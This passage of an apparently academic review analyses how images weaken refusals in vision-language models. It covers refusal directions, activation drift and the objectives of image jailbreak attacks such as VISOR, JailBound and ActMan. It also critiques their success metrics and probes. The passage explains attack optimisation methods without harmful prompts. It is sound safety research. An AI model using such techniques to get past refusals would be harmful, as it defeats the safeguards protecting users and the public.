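The warnings are the weakest part of the case. Wei and colleagues detected them with a list of words and phrases. Some, such as "illegal" and "unethical", are good signs of a warning, but the list also includes "please note that" and "it is essential to". In one jailbreak answer printed in the paper, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection, although the same answer ends with a real warning. A model usually commits to answering in its first few words, while a warning may come a hundred words later. By then the model can also draw on the harmful text it has just written, so a late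 warning is poor evidence of what the activations encoded at the start.

The probes are applied at the right moment, but the harmless and harmful inputs came from different sources. Ordinary questions about photographs differ from HADES requests in wording, topic and the look of the images, and a probe could rely on any of these differences. The separation between refused and fulfilled requests is more convincing because these requests come from the same test sets. However, both explanations predict that separation. They differ on whether fulfilled harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, and the difference in sources matters for that comparison.

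Wei and colleagues also tested how the shift varies with the image by adding different amounts of noise to HADES pictures, up to pure noise. Clearer harmful content produced a larger shift along the jailbreak direction and a higher attack success rate. In another test, they ranked the five generated pictures that HADES provides for each request by how well they matched the request's text, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Better matches produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks. The requests were the same at every rank, so their wording could not have caused the trend.

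Adding a vector along the jailbreak direction to a model's activations can also cause jailbreaks, without any change to the text or image. Wei and colleagues did this for requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused, and between 67.7% and 80.1% of them became jailbreaks, depending on the vector's strength. Random vectors of the same length had this effect on at most 1.6%. Directions computed from different test sets and types of image were also similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7 in the layer they compared.

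This is good evidence that moving along the jailbreak direction can cause a jailbreak, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the harm. The direction runs from refused requests to fulfilled ones, so moving along it should produce more answers whether the model missed the harm or ignored it.

### Drift that leaves the refusal direction alone

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, studied three open-weight models that take text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They estimated a refusal direction, *r*, from text alone by subtracting the average activation of fulfilled harmful requests from that of refused ones. When they sent harmful requests as images, sound or mixtures, the refused and fulfilled ones were still broadly ordered along *r*, so the models did not appear to have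 a separate refusal direction for each kind of input.

Images and sound did, however, move the activations in other directions. Guo and colleagues measured this drift by presenting the same 472 harmful requests in different formats and averaging the difference between each version's activation and that of its text version. They then removed the part of the average that lay along the refusal direction, *r*, as directional ablation does with an activation, leaving a drift vector, *g*. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and the average difference is (−1, 3), *g* is (0, 3). This vector captures how an image moves the activation away from text, excluding any direct movement towards or away from refusal.

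As this drift grew, refused and fulfilled requests overlapped more along the refusal direction. Guo and colleagues measured the overlap with the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each point is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. It is near 1 when the groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. In all three models, the coefficient fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. The researchers call this pattern safety geometry collapse.

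Images caused the most drift and were also the hardest inputs to refuse. Qwen3-Omni-30B fulfilled an average of 83.8% of harmful requests across the image formats, but 20.8% of those presented as audio. The judge counted only answers showing that the model had understood the request, which removes much of the comprehension problem that Wei and colleagues raised. Images and audio also differ in other ways, so the correlation alone cannot show that drift causes the failures.

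Guo and colleagues tested whether drift contributed to the failures by subtracting a multiple of *g* from the activations. In the small example, this changes the second number but not the first, which is the position along the refusal direction. Attack success generally fell as they subtracted more, and the refused and fulfilled requests moved apart again, which suggests that drift played a part.

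Reducing the drift in the earlier layers restored refusals, because the later layers then moved harmful requests towards refusal. They moved harmless requests much less. The harmful requests that the model had originally fulfilled moved the most.

The researchers subtracted the same vector from every request's activations in this test, so the vector could not have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The later layers must have used a difference that was already in the activations. In these models, then, an image left at least some of that difference intact but moved the activations into a region where the later layers used it poorly.

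Whether this counts as recognising the harm depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues describe the model as recovering its ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests, which sounds closer to Zou and colleagues' view. But if information about harm is present and does not lead to a refusal, that also fits Wei and colleagues' proposal. The disagreement is partly about where in the model's computation recognition happens.

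Guo and colleagues and Zou and colleagues disagree about which part of the shift weakens the refusal. Zou and colleagues attribute the weakening to movement along the line between unsafe and safe text. Guo and colleagues excluded movement along their refusal direction and still found an effect. Both parts could contribute, since an image might push a request towards the harmless side and make harmless and harmful requests harder to tell apart.

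### Same direction, different distance

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured the image-induced shift at three depths in each of five models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral families. For each model, the researchers took harmful requests that it refused as text alone and added either a benign image or one designed to jailbreak the model.

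Benign and jailbreak images moved the activations in nearly the same direction. In one middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, their average shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.949, an angle of about 18 degrees. The lowest similarity across the 15 combinations of model and layer was 0.75, or about 41 degrees. Shifts for individual requests varied more. In the same LLaVA layer, their cosine similarity with the average benign shift had a mean of 0.679, but it was positive for every request.

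Yin and colleagues conclude that most of the shift in activations comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows, which would explain why a blank image can weaken refusals. Jailbreak images moved the activations farther than benign images did in the same LLaVA layer, and the researchers argue that this distance distinguishes the two. In noise and matching tests by Wei and colleagues, the content of the image also mattered, since more harmful or more relevant images moved activations farther along the jailbreak direction.

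Wei and colleagues also report that harmless images paired with harmless requests hardly moved along the jailbreak direction. Yin and colleagues' audit found that benign images attached to harmful requests caused nearly the same movement as jailbreak images. These findings are compatible if an image moves a request towards a jailbreak mainly when there is a refusal to weaken.

The claim that distance separates benign from jailbreak images is less secure. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two apart and scored each by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random jailbreak image above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers using the position along the shared direction averaged 0.66, and those using the length of the component at right angles to it averaged 0.59. The researchers take this as evidence that the useful signal lies along the shared direction.

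But classifiers that used the whole activation averaged 0.988, and removing the shared direction barely changed their scores. Nearly all the information about the type of image must therefore also be available outside that direction. The 0.59 score is low because a vector's length doesn't show which way it points. Distance along the shared direction carries some information, but it is not the main difference between benign and jailbreak images. The 0.988 average doesn't prove that the models recognised harm, because a classifier might rely on features such as text printed in the picture.

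Yin and colleagues also compared the benign-image shift with a direction computed from refused and fulfilled text requests. Their definition doesn't specify the sign of that direction, but in their explanation they treat it as running from refusal to compliance, the reverse of *r*. The cosine similarity was positive in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. On average, a benign image therefore pushed activations roughly in the direction from refusal to compliance.

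The shift and the text direction overlap only partly. If a shift is ten units long and its cosine similarity with the text direction is 0.35, it moves the activation 3.5 units along that direction and about 9.4 units at right angles to it. Zou and colleagues' explanation concerns movement along the text direction, while Guo and colleagues' drift is movement at right angles to it. The audit's average is consistent with both.

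The paper gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000 for getting 15 positive results by chance. That figure assumes the 15 measurements are independent, but three came from each of the five models. Counting each model once would give a probability of 1 in 32, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence.

The image-induced direction also differed between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations with the same number of dimensions, but their directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.04. A defence that uses a correction computed on one model may therefore fail on another. The difference is little evidence of whether images weaken refusals by the same mechanism in both models, because two separately trained models can encode the same thing along unrelated directions.

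### What would decide between the explanations?

The sharpest conflict is between Zou and colleagues' 65% and Wei and colleagues' nearly perfect probes. The two groups used different requests, so both results could be right. A model may fail to connect the harm with the question when only the picture conveys it. If the text states the harm outright, the information is easy to find, so the failure must come later. If this explains the conflict, the two groups have described different failures that lead to the same kind of answer.

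A decisive experiment would present the same harmful requests in two forms, one stating the harm in the text and the other showing it only in the picture. Each would appear with no image, a blank one, an unrelated one and a related one. The harmless requests would have to match the harmful ones in topic, wording and image style, so that a probe could not tell them apart by their source. A separate test would check whether the model understood each picture.

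The probe would also have to measure harm separately from refusal. Researchers could train it on harmful requests that the model fulfils and harmless ones that it refuses. If adding an image lowered the harm score before the first word of a jailbreak answer, that would support Zou and colleagues. If the score stayed high and the model still answered, that would support Wei and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in text models, which suggests a way to test why an image weakens a refusal. Researchers could strengthen only the harmfulness signal in a vision-language model. If refusals returned, the image had probably weakened that signal. If refusals returned only after a push along the refusal direction, the signal was probably intact but no longer triggered refusal. Existing corrections do not show which explanation is right, because removing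 different parts of the shift that the image causes in the activations can reduce jailbreaks in the same model.

The answer may also depend on the age of the model. Wei and colleagues paired openly harmful text with images that combined pictures and keywords. Across three test sets, they measured attack success rates of 49.8% to 84.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.4% to 7.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Guo and colleagues presented harmful requests as images and measured a rate of 83.8% on Qwen3-Omni-30B. The models, requests and judges differ, so the gap between the two Qwen3 results only weakly suggests that newer models have become better at refusing harm stated in text than harm conveyed by an image. Zou and colleagues developed their explanation for harm conveyed by an image, and it most needs testing on current models.

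## What do the attacks optimise?

Image attacks differ in their objective, which determines whether a small change to the pixels counts as progress. Some measure the likelihood that the model writes a chosen answer. Others compare the model's activations with those a steering vector would produce, with a boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, or with the activations for harmless requests.

The imaginary model with two numbers per activation shows how these objectives differ. The first number is the position along the refusal direction, and the second covers everything else, such as the topic. A harmful request with an ordinary photograph attached produces the activation (3, 1), and the model refuses. Harmless requests form two clusters, with cooking questions at (1, −1) and software questions at (1, 3), so their average is (1, 1). An attacker can choose between two altered photographs.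 Image A moves the harmful request to (1.8, 1), and image B moves it to (1, 3).

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a model can have more than one refusal direction, so the two-dimensional picture is useful only for comparing the objectives.

### The likelihood of a chosen answer

Early adversarial images made classifiers mislabel pictures. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Qi, Huang and colleagues used the same technique to jailbreak vision-language models. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and optimised an image to make a model as likely as possible to write them.

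The likelihood of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. A three-token sentence with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.01. Any change to the image that raises the likelihood of the chosen sentences improves the objective, whatever its effect on the activations.

Qi and colleagues optimised the image without including a user's request, then attached it to harmful requests. They found that it weakened refusals in three open-weight models, even for requests unrelated to the 66 sentences. According to the paper, OpenAI confirmed similar threats in its private tests of GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input, and added protections.

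The breadth of the effect surprised the researchers, although they had chosen the method by analogy with prompt tuning. Prompt tuning adapts a model to a task by optimising its input while leaving its weights unchanged. A few examples can be enough for the model to handle new cases. Similarly, an image optimised on a few dozen hostile sentences might put the model into a general pattern of harmful answering. This behavioural explanation does not identify which activations the image changed.

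This objective has no target point in the two-dimensional picture, so the attacker has to compare images A and B by running the rest of the model from each image's activation and measuring how probable the chosen sentences become.

### The activations a steering vector would produce

Normally, only someone who runs a model can add a steering vector to its activations. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, tested whether an image could have the same effect. They recorded a model's activations for a prompt with an ordinary image and added the steering vector to them. The result became the target for a new image. If *h* is the activation that the new image produces and *t* is the target, the objective is the squared distance between them,

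‖*h* − *t*‖²,

which the optimisation makes as small as possible.

In the picture, a steering vector of (−2, 0) moves the refused request from (3, 1) to a target of (1, 1). Because the target includes both numbers, an image that weakens refusal but also changes the topic scores worse than one that only weakens refusal.

Phute and Balakrishnan optimised a single image across many prompts. This is harder than adding a steering vector, which is the same for every prompt, because an image's effect on the activations depends on the text beside it. An image may bring the activations close to the target for some prompts but not for others, and some targets may be impossible to reach with any image.

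VISOR was tested on two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much probability a model gave to one of two prepared answers, such as a refusal and a compliant reply. On LLaVA-1.5, the steering vector reduced the refusal score from 64.3 to 33.4, and the image reduced it to 41.7. On Idefics2, the vector reduced it from 52.0 to 30.0, but the image reduced it further, to 23.1. A perfect imitation of the vector would have produced the same score, so the image must also have changed something that the vector did not. The scores measure which prepared answer a model favoured, and it might behave differently when writing a harmful answer of its own.

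### The other side of a boundary

*JailBound* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its attack on research into latent knowledge, which is information in a model's activations that its answers may not reveal. It hypothesises that a boundary separates safe from unsafe inputs in a vision-language model's activations, and that an attack could aim at the safe side.

Song and colleagues estimated the boundary by training linear probes with logistic regression. A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the input is unsafe. All the points with the same total form a flat surface, which is a straight line in two dimensions. In the picture, a probe trained to separate the harmful request from the two harmless clusters would put the line halfway between them, where the first number is 2.

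The weights also give the shortest path across the boundary, which is at right angles to it. JailBound sets a target along this path and measures the distance to it, as VISOR measures the distance to a steered activation. For the request at (3, 1), the target might be (1.8, 1), just past the line. A second part of the objective is meant to keep the movement straight across the boundary, and a third limits the changes to the input.

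JailBound alters the image and the text together. Song and colleagues argue that attacks which treat the two separately miss how they interact. In their tests, changing the image alone succeeded less often than the joint attack on all three open-weight models.

Moving activations across the boundary can make a model stop refusing without making it answer the question. When Song and colleagues removed the limit on changes to the input, the attack success rate rose from 91.4% to 95.2%, but the answers' average relevance score fell from 4.67 to 3.48 out of 5.

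### Resemblance to harmless requests

The image part of ActMan, the attack by Hao and colleagues, combines two objectives. The first is to shift the decoder's attention from the harmful words in the request to the image, which starts out as a harmless picture. The second is to make the activation at the end of the input more like the activations of harmless requests.

For the first objective, a separate language model marks the harmful words. The attack then changes the pixels to reduce the ratio of the average attention on those words to the average attention on the image tokens. If the averages are 0.04 and 0.01, the ratio is 4. Doubling the attention on the image reduces it to 2, even if attention on the harmful words stays the same. A lower ratio therefore doesn't prove that the model attends less to the harmful words. In the example that Hao and colleagues show, attention on the image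 clearly rose.

The second objective uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. Each pair of points has a similarity score, which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The measure adds the average similarity within the first collection to that within the second, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is zero if the collections are identical.

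In ActMan, one collection contains the activations of many harmless requests, and the other contains only the attacked activation. The similarities within each collection don't depend on the image, so the attack can reduce the measure only by raising the average similarity between the attacked activation and the harmless ones. Suppose the average similarity among the harmless activations is 0.6, and the attacked activation has a similarity of 1 with itself. If its average similarity to the harmless ones rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the measure falls from 0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 to 0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

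Minimising maximum mean discrepancy differs from aiming at the average harmless activation because it can place an activation inside one of the clusters, close to many harmless activations. In the picture, the average is (1, 1), midway between cooking and software, where there are no requests.

ActMan also rewords the request, then picks the version whose answer ends with an activation most like those of harmful answers. The attack thus tries to make the input look harmless and the output look harmful. In Hao and colleagues' tests, choosing by activation added only about one to three percentage points to the success rate of rewording without this selection.

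### How the objectives rank the same images

The table gives the scores of the ordinary photograph and the two altered ones under each objective that has a target in the picture. The similarity score falls from 1 at a distance of zero to 0.14 at two units.

| Objective | Ordinary photograph (3, 1) | Image A (1.8, 1) | Image B (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the steered activation, (1, 1); lower is better | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
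| Squared distance to a point just past the boundary, (1.8, 1); lower is better | 1.44 | 0 | 4.64 |
| Average similarity to harmless requests; higher is better | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Image B goes further along the refusal direction than image A, and it also crosses the boundary. But it is no closer to the steered activation than the ordinary photograph is, because it changes the second number too much. It is easily the best of the three by resemblance, since its activation exactly matches those of the software questions.

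That might not help the attacker. If the activation that determines the first word is identical to the one a software question produces, the model will start its answer as it would for a software question. It may still return to the harmful request, because later words can draw on the original text through attention. None of the three measures shows whether it does.

### Why aim inside the model?

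Maximising the probability of one chosen sentence can favour the less effective attack. Suppose one image makes a model fulfil a request in 90% of its answers, but the chosen sentence has a probability of only one in a million because those answers are worded differently. Another image leaves the refusal rate at 95% but raises the sentence's probability to one in a thousand. The likelihood objective ranks the second image higher. A target defined on the model's activations avoids this problem if it captures what compliant answers have in common before their wording is determined.

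Another reason, according to Song and colleagues, is that earlier attacks lacked a clear direction and often got stuck in local optima, which are points where every small change makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. An internal target does provide a direction in activation space, but the attacker can only change pixels, and the calculation from pixels to activations is also complicated enough to have local optima.

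Hao and colleagues argue that attacks that optimise for an answer can leave the activations looking abnormal, so the model refuses at the outset. Even when the model starts to comply, it may become evasive later. ActMan therefore has separate objectives for the beginning and end of the answer.

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) also provides direct evidence that changing activations inside a vision-language model can control whether it answers. The paper studied ordinary image questions that models sometimes declined to answer. Suppressing the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision made them decline less often, and the recovered answers generally matched the picture. Strengthening the direction made them decline more often. Because the questions were harmless, the results support the general idea of an internal target more than they support any particular jailbreak.

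Hao and colleagues provide the closest comparison between the two approaches. With the original wording of the requests, ActMan's images succeeded more often than those made with Qi and colleagues' method on all four open-weight models and both test sets. But ActMan made a new image for each request, while the older method used one image for all requests, so ActMan's advantage could come from this tailoring as well as from the internal target.

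### What a probe reads and what causes a refusal

An internal target helps an attack only if reaching it changes the model's behaviour. A probe can separate safe from unsafe inputs perfectly by using a feature that has no effect on refusals. Suppose all the harmful requests used to train a probe came with drawings and all the harmless ones with photographs. If a direction separate from the refusal direction recorded this difference, the probe could rely on it alone. An attack could then move a drawing's activations to the photograph side of the probe's boundary without changing their position along the refusal direction, and the model would still refuse.

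Something similar happens with text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to recognise harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but only 0% to 43.4% accurate on harmful requests from two other datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the models, did nearly as well on the original datasets.

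To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes labelled most of them harmless. The probes had therefore learned to detect how harmful requests are phrased, along with or instead of their harmfulness.

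These findings make it hard to interpret the 100% accuracy that Song and colleagues report for JailBound's probes across all the layers they examined. They trained the probes and tested the attack on the same dataset, MM-SafetyBench, so the result does not show whether the boundary would hold for other requests.

High accuracy also does not determine where the boundary lies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) trained logistic-regression probes to classify true and false statements. As a technical setting varied, the probes' training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the features they relied on changed. Different boundaries can fit the same data, and the shortest paths across them point in different directions.

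An attack can move activations partly in the wrong direction even when it uses an accurate boundary. Suppose another imaginary model produces (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3) for harmful requests, and (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) for harmless ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so this score is a perfect probe. The averages, (4, 2) and (2, 2), differ only in the first number. The shortest path from (4, 2) to a score of 0 ends at (3, 3). An attack that follows it lowers the first number by only 1, half the difference between the averages, and raises the second by 1, which doesn't help if only the first affects refusal.

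*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) discusses this weakness of logistic regression and proposes using the difference between the averages instead. In its experiments, the resulting directions were about as accurate as those from logistic regression and had more influence on the models' outputs. But *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found the reverse when it studied which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model obeyed. The direction that separated the cases best was a variant of the difference in averages, but adding it to the model's activations barely changed the model's behaviour, raising the score from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of several logistic-regression directions raised it to 0.530.

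A probe that detects harm correctly may still give an attacker the wrong target, since recognising harm and refusing can be separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, which means they are nearly at right angles.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by adding a question to each request about whether it could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The right answer for a harmless request was therefore "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Both directions could make the model refuse an ordinary harmless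 request, but only the harmfulness direction changed its assessment of the request.

The same distinction affects how to interpret ActMan. Hao and colleagues say that their image suppresses the model's perception of harm, and show activations moving towards those of harmless requests. They measured this at the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues point out that a jailbreak may resemble harmless requests at that position only because the model accepts both. The resemblance could still be a useful objective for an attacker, but it doesn't show that the model mistook the request for a harmless one.

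A representation of harm that detects harmful requests perfectly can still be an imprecise way to control refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used one to detect every harmful request in a jailbreak test on a small Qwen model, with no false alarms. With the harm direction added to its activations, the model refused 71% to 83% of the harmful requests at the best settings, but also 40% to 50% of the harmless ones.

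A successful attack also doesn't show that a probe has found the cause of refusals. When Song and colleagues removed the part of JailBound's objective that measures distance to the target, the attack's success rate fell from 91.4% to 82.7%. The target seems to help, but the attack usually worked without it. This version kept the part of the objective that controls the direction of movement, as well as the changes to the text.

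A more direct test would add the probe's direction to the activations without changing the image or text, as Wei and colleagues did with their jailbreak direction. A similar check is easy with VISOR because its target comes from a steering vector, and researchers can measure that vector's effect on the model before optimising an image.

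## How well do the attacks work on open-weight models?

In their developers' own tests, ActMan, JailBound and VISOR all weakened refusals in open-weight models. ActMan succeeded on 63% to 88% of harmful requests, depending on the model, and JailBound on 91% to 97%. VISOR reduced models' preference for refusing, but its developers did not test whether the models wrote harmful answers. It is hard to tell how much of the success comes from manipulating activations, because ActMan and JailBound also change the text, and many of the test requests succeed without any attack.

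### ActMan against older attacks

Hao and colleagues tested ActMan on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, in versions with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They took the requests from MM-SafetyBench and from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions. They scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier, which counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful and fulfilled the request.

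The researchers ran five older attacks on the same models, and the table compares ActMan with the best of them in each case. The best was usually HIMRD, which splits a harmful request between the image and the text, and otherwise FigStep, which writes the request into the image.

| Model | AdvBench, ActMan | AdvBench, best older attack | MM-SafetyBench, ActMan | MM-SafetyBench, best older attack |
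|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 80.38% | 77.88% (HIMRD) | 83.51% | 76.73% (HIMRD) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 88.08% | 83.27% (HIMRD) | 85.06% | 83.69% (HIMRD) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.69% | 64.42% (HIMRD) | 64.17% | 63.39% (HIMRD) |
| InternVL2.5 | 64.81% | 60.00% (FigStep) | 62.68% | 60.65% (FigStep) |

ActMan came first in seven of the eight cases and lost to HIMRD on Qwen2.5-VL with AdvBench. Its average lead over the best older attack was 2.7 percentage points. Some of the individual leads could be due to chance. The 2.5-point lead on MiniGPT-4 with AdvBench, for example, is a difference of 13 requests out of 520.

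The paper's headline figure is larger, an average improvement of 12.06%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 50% to 56% would count as 12%. The figure also compares ActMan only with HIMRD, which did unusually badly on InternVL2.5, reaching 46.15% on AdvBench. On the other three models, ActMan's relative gain over HIMRD averages about 3%.

The number of tries also affects the results. ActMan gets the target model's answers to several rewordings before it picks one. In tests on text models, Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of which method is better.

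### What each part of ActMan contributes

Hao and colleagues also tested the parts of ActMan separately. Each cell in the table shows the success rate on AdvBench, then the rate on MM-SafetyBench, both in per cent.

| Version | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.54 / 38.99 | 3.85 / 40.83 | 0.19 / 36.61 | 0.77 / 32.14 |
| Altered image only | 64.23 / 52.44 | 61.35 / 54.52 | 35.38 / 36.90 | 37.12 / 37.26 |
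| Rewording only | 77.88 / 75.71 | 66.92 / 67.26 | 47.12 / 47.74 | 46.73 / 45.06 |
| Rewording chosen by activations | 79.42 / 76.55 | 67.69 / 68.39 | 50.38 / 50.60 | 47.50 / 47.62 |
| Full attack | 80.38 / 83.51 | 88.08 / 85.06 | 62.69 / 64.17 | 64.81 / 62.68 |

Rewording alone beat the altered image alone in all eight cases, although a separate language model writes the new wording without using anything from inside the target model. Choosing among the rewordings by their activations added only 0.77 to 3.26 points on AdvBench and 0.84 to 2.86 on MM-SafetyBench.

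On AdvBench, adding the altered image to the chosen wording raised the success rate by 20.39 points on LLaVA-1.6, 12.31 on Qwen2.5-VL and 17.31 on InternVL2.5, but by only 0.96 on MiniGPT-4. Adding the chosen wording to the altered image raised it more in every case, by between 16 and 31 points across both sets.

The image alone raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.19% to 35.38% on AdvBench, but only from 36.61% to 36.90% on MM-SafetyBench. One possible reason is that, when attacks on MM-SafetyBench failed, the model was often already answering, but too mildly for the judge to call the answer harmful. Weakening its refusals would then change little, while the rewording, which asks for detailed steps, could turn a mild answer into a harmful one. The paper gives no refusal rates that would test this explanation.

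It is also unclear how much of the image's effect depends on its internal targets. The image is optimized for two objectives, one for attention and one for resemblance to harmless requests. On AdvBench, using either objective alone achieved at least 80% of the success rate of using both. The two objectives may change much the same thing inside the model, or any strong disturbance of the image may produce part of the effect.

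Hao and colleagues did not include a control with random noise of the same strength, which would help separate these possibilities. They did test images made with Qi and colleagues' older method, under the same limit on pixel changes. On Qwen2.5-VL, these images succeeded on only 0.58% of AdvBench requests and lowered the success rate on MM-SafetyBench to 16.96%, less than half the rate with no attack. Changing the pixels a lot is therefore not enough by itself. But the older method uses one image for all requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the internal target.

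Wei and colleagues changed activations directly and compared their jailbreak direction with random vectors. Yin and colleagues used a similar control when they tried to undo the effect of an image, and a random change of equal size did not bring the model any closer to its behaviour without the image. Direction matters in these experiments, but neither tested ActMan's images.

Hao and colleagues show that their images moved activations towards those of harmless requests, but they show this for MiniGPT-4, the model on which the image added least to the reworded requests. A more informative test would check, on all four models, whether the requests whose activations moved farthest were the ones that succeeded.

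The results are evidence that ActMan's images help, especially when combined with new wording, but not that activation manipulation accounts for most of the attack's success.

### JailBound and its starting point

Song and colleagues report that JailBound had an average success rate of 94.32% on three open-weight models, using requests from MM-SafetyBench. They also tested each model with no attack and with only part of the attack.

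| Version | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.11% | 30.72% | 57.70% |
| Altered image only | 82.04% | 54.81% | 73.96% |
| Altered text only | 80.43% | 66.21% | 82.13% |
| Both, optimised separately | 88.25% | 80.42% | 91.40% |
| Both, optimised together | 94.38% | 91.40% | 97.19% |

The average with no attack was already 53.8%, so JailBound added about 40 points. Optimising the image and text together worked better than optimising them separately on all three models.

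The starting rates are high partly because MM-SafetyBench includes topics that models often discuss when asked, such as financial advice, health and government decisions. Llama-3.2 counted as jailbroken on 89.74% of the financial-advice requests with no attack, which left little room for an attack to raise the rate. Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, started at 2.94% for illegal activity and 7.41% for fraud, and JailBound raised these rates to 82.35% and 89.81%. The altered text alone also reached 89.81% for fraud, so the image made no difference to the final rate.

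One way to allow for the starting rate is to divide the increase by the share of requests that originally failed. If *B* is the success rate without an attack and *A* the rate with it, the result is

(*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

For Llama-3.2, this is (0.9438 − 0.7311) / (1 − 0.7311), or about 79%, compared with 88% for Qwen2.5-VL and 93% for MiniGPT-4. By this measure, the attack was somewhat less effective on Llama-3.2 than on Qwen2.5-VL, although its final success rate was higher on Llama-3.2. The same calculation gives 43% for ActMan on Qwen2.5-VL with MM-SafetyBench. The formula is accurate only if the judge is reliable, which is doubtful for JailBound.

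### What JailBound's judge counts

Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal templates. An irrelevant or meaningless answer could therefore count as a success, as happened with the translation-based attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

The list can also cause successful attacks to be counted as failures. Besides obvious refusals, it contains ordinary words such as "however", "public", "note" and "cannot", which a detailed harmful answer could easily include. More than 90% of answers avoided every entry, which is surprising for such a broad list. The answers may have been short, or the program may have applied the list more narrowly than the paper describes.

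A second measure suggests that most answers were useful to the person asking. GPT-4o and human raters scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or irrelevant content, to 5, for an answer that lets the user complete the task, and the full attack averaged 4.67. The human raters were all co-authors and were instructed to ignore whether the answers were factually correct.

The average relevance score is too high to fit the reported success rate of 91.40%. If the other 8.6% of answers were refusals and scored 0, the average could be at most 0.914 × 5 = 4.57. Either the phrase list counted some useful answers as refusals, or the relevance score covers only some of the answers. In the second case, the average is weaker evidence of how well the attack works overall.

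Attacks also can't be compared safely across papers, because the papers measure success differently. With no attack, MiniGPT-4 had a success rate of 57.70% on MM-SafetyBench in JailBound's tests and 38.99% in ActMan's, although both used a version with 13 billion parameters. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports 12.02% for a model of the same name. On AdvBench, however, *Defense-to-Attack* reports a higher rate than ActMan, 23.00% compared with 6.54%. No fixed correction could make these figures comparable, since the papers may differ in model version, choice of requests, accompanying image and judge.

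Even with careful judges, an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge and the requests used. *VERA-V* (2025) tested FigStep on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with requests from HarmBench and measured a success rate of 13.0% with the HarmBench judge and 30.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Hao and colleagues also used the HarmBench classifier and measured 43.65% for FigStep on the same model, but with requests from AdvBench. So JailBound's 91.40% and ActMan's 64.17% on Qwen2.5-VL do not show that JailBound is the stronger attack, even though both were measured on MM-SafetyBench.

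### What a perfect probe can show

Song and colleagues say that their probes identified the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs with 100% accuracy in every layer. But in their appendix they report near-perfect accuracy in the deeper layers and poor accuracy in the earliest ones.

The accuracy is also less impressive if it was measured on the training examples. A straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labelled, unless the points lie on one line. More generally, a linear probe on activations with *D* numbers can fit any labelling of *D* + 1 points, apart from special arrangements. Models of this size have several thousand numbers per activation, and MM-SafetyBench has 1,719 examples according to the paper, so a probe could fit even random labels.

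The appendix plots accuracy during training, and the description of the probes mentions no separate test set. Only accuracy on new examples can show that a probe has found a general pattern. The contrast between layers is still somewhat informative, because the poor results in the earliest layers show that a perfect fit was not automatic.

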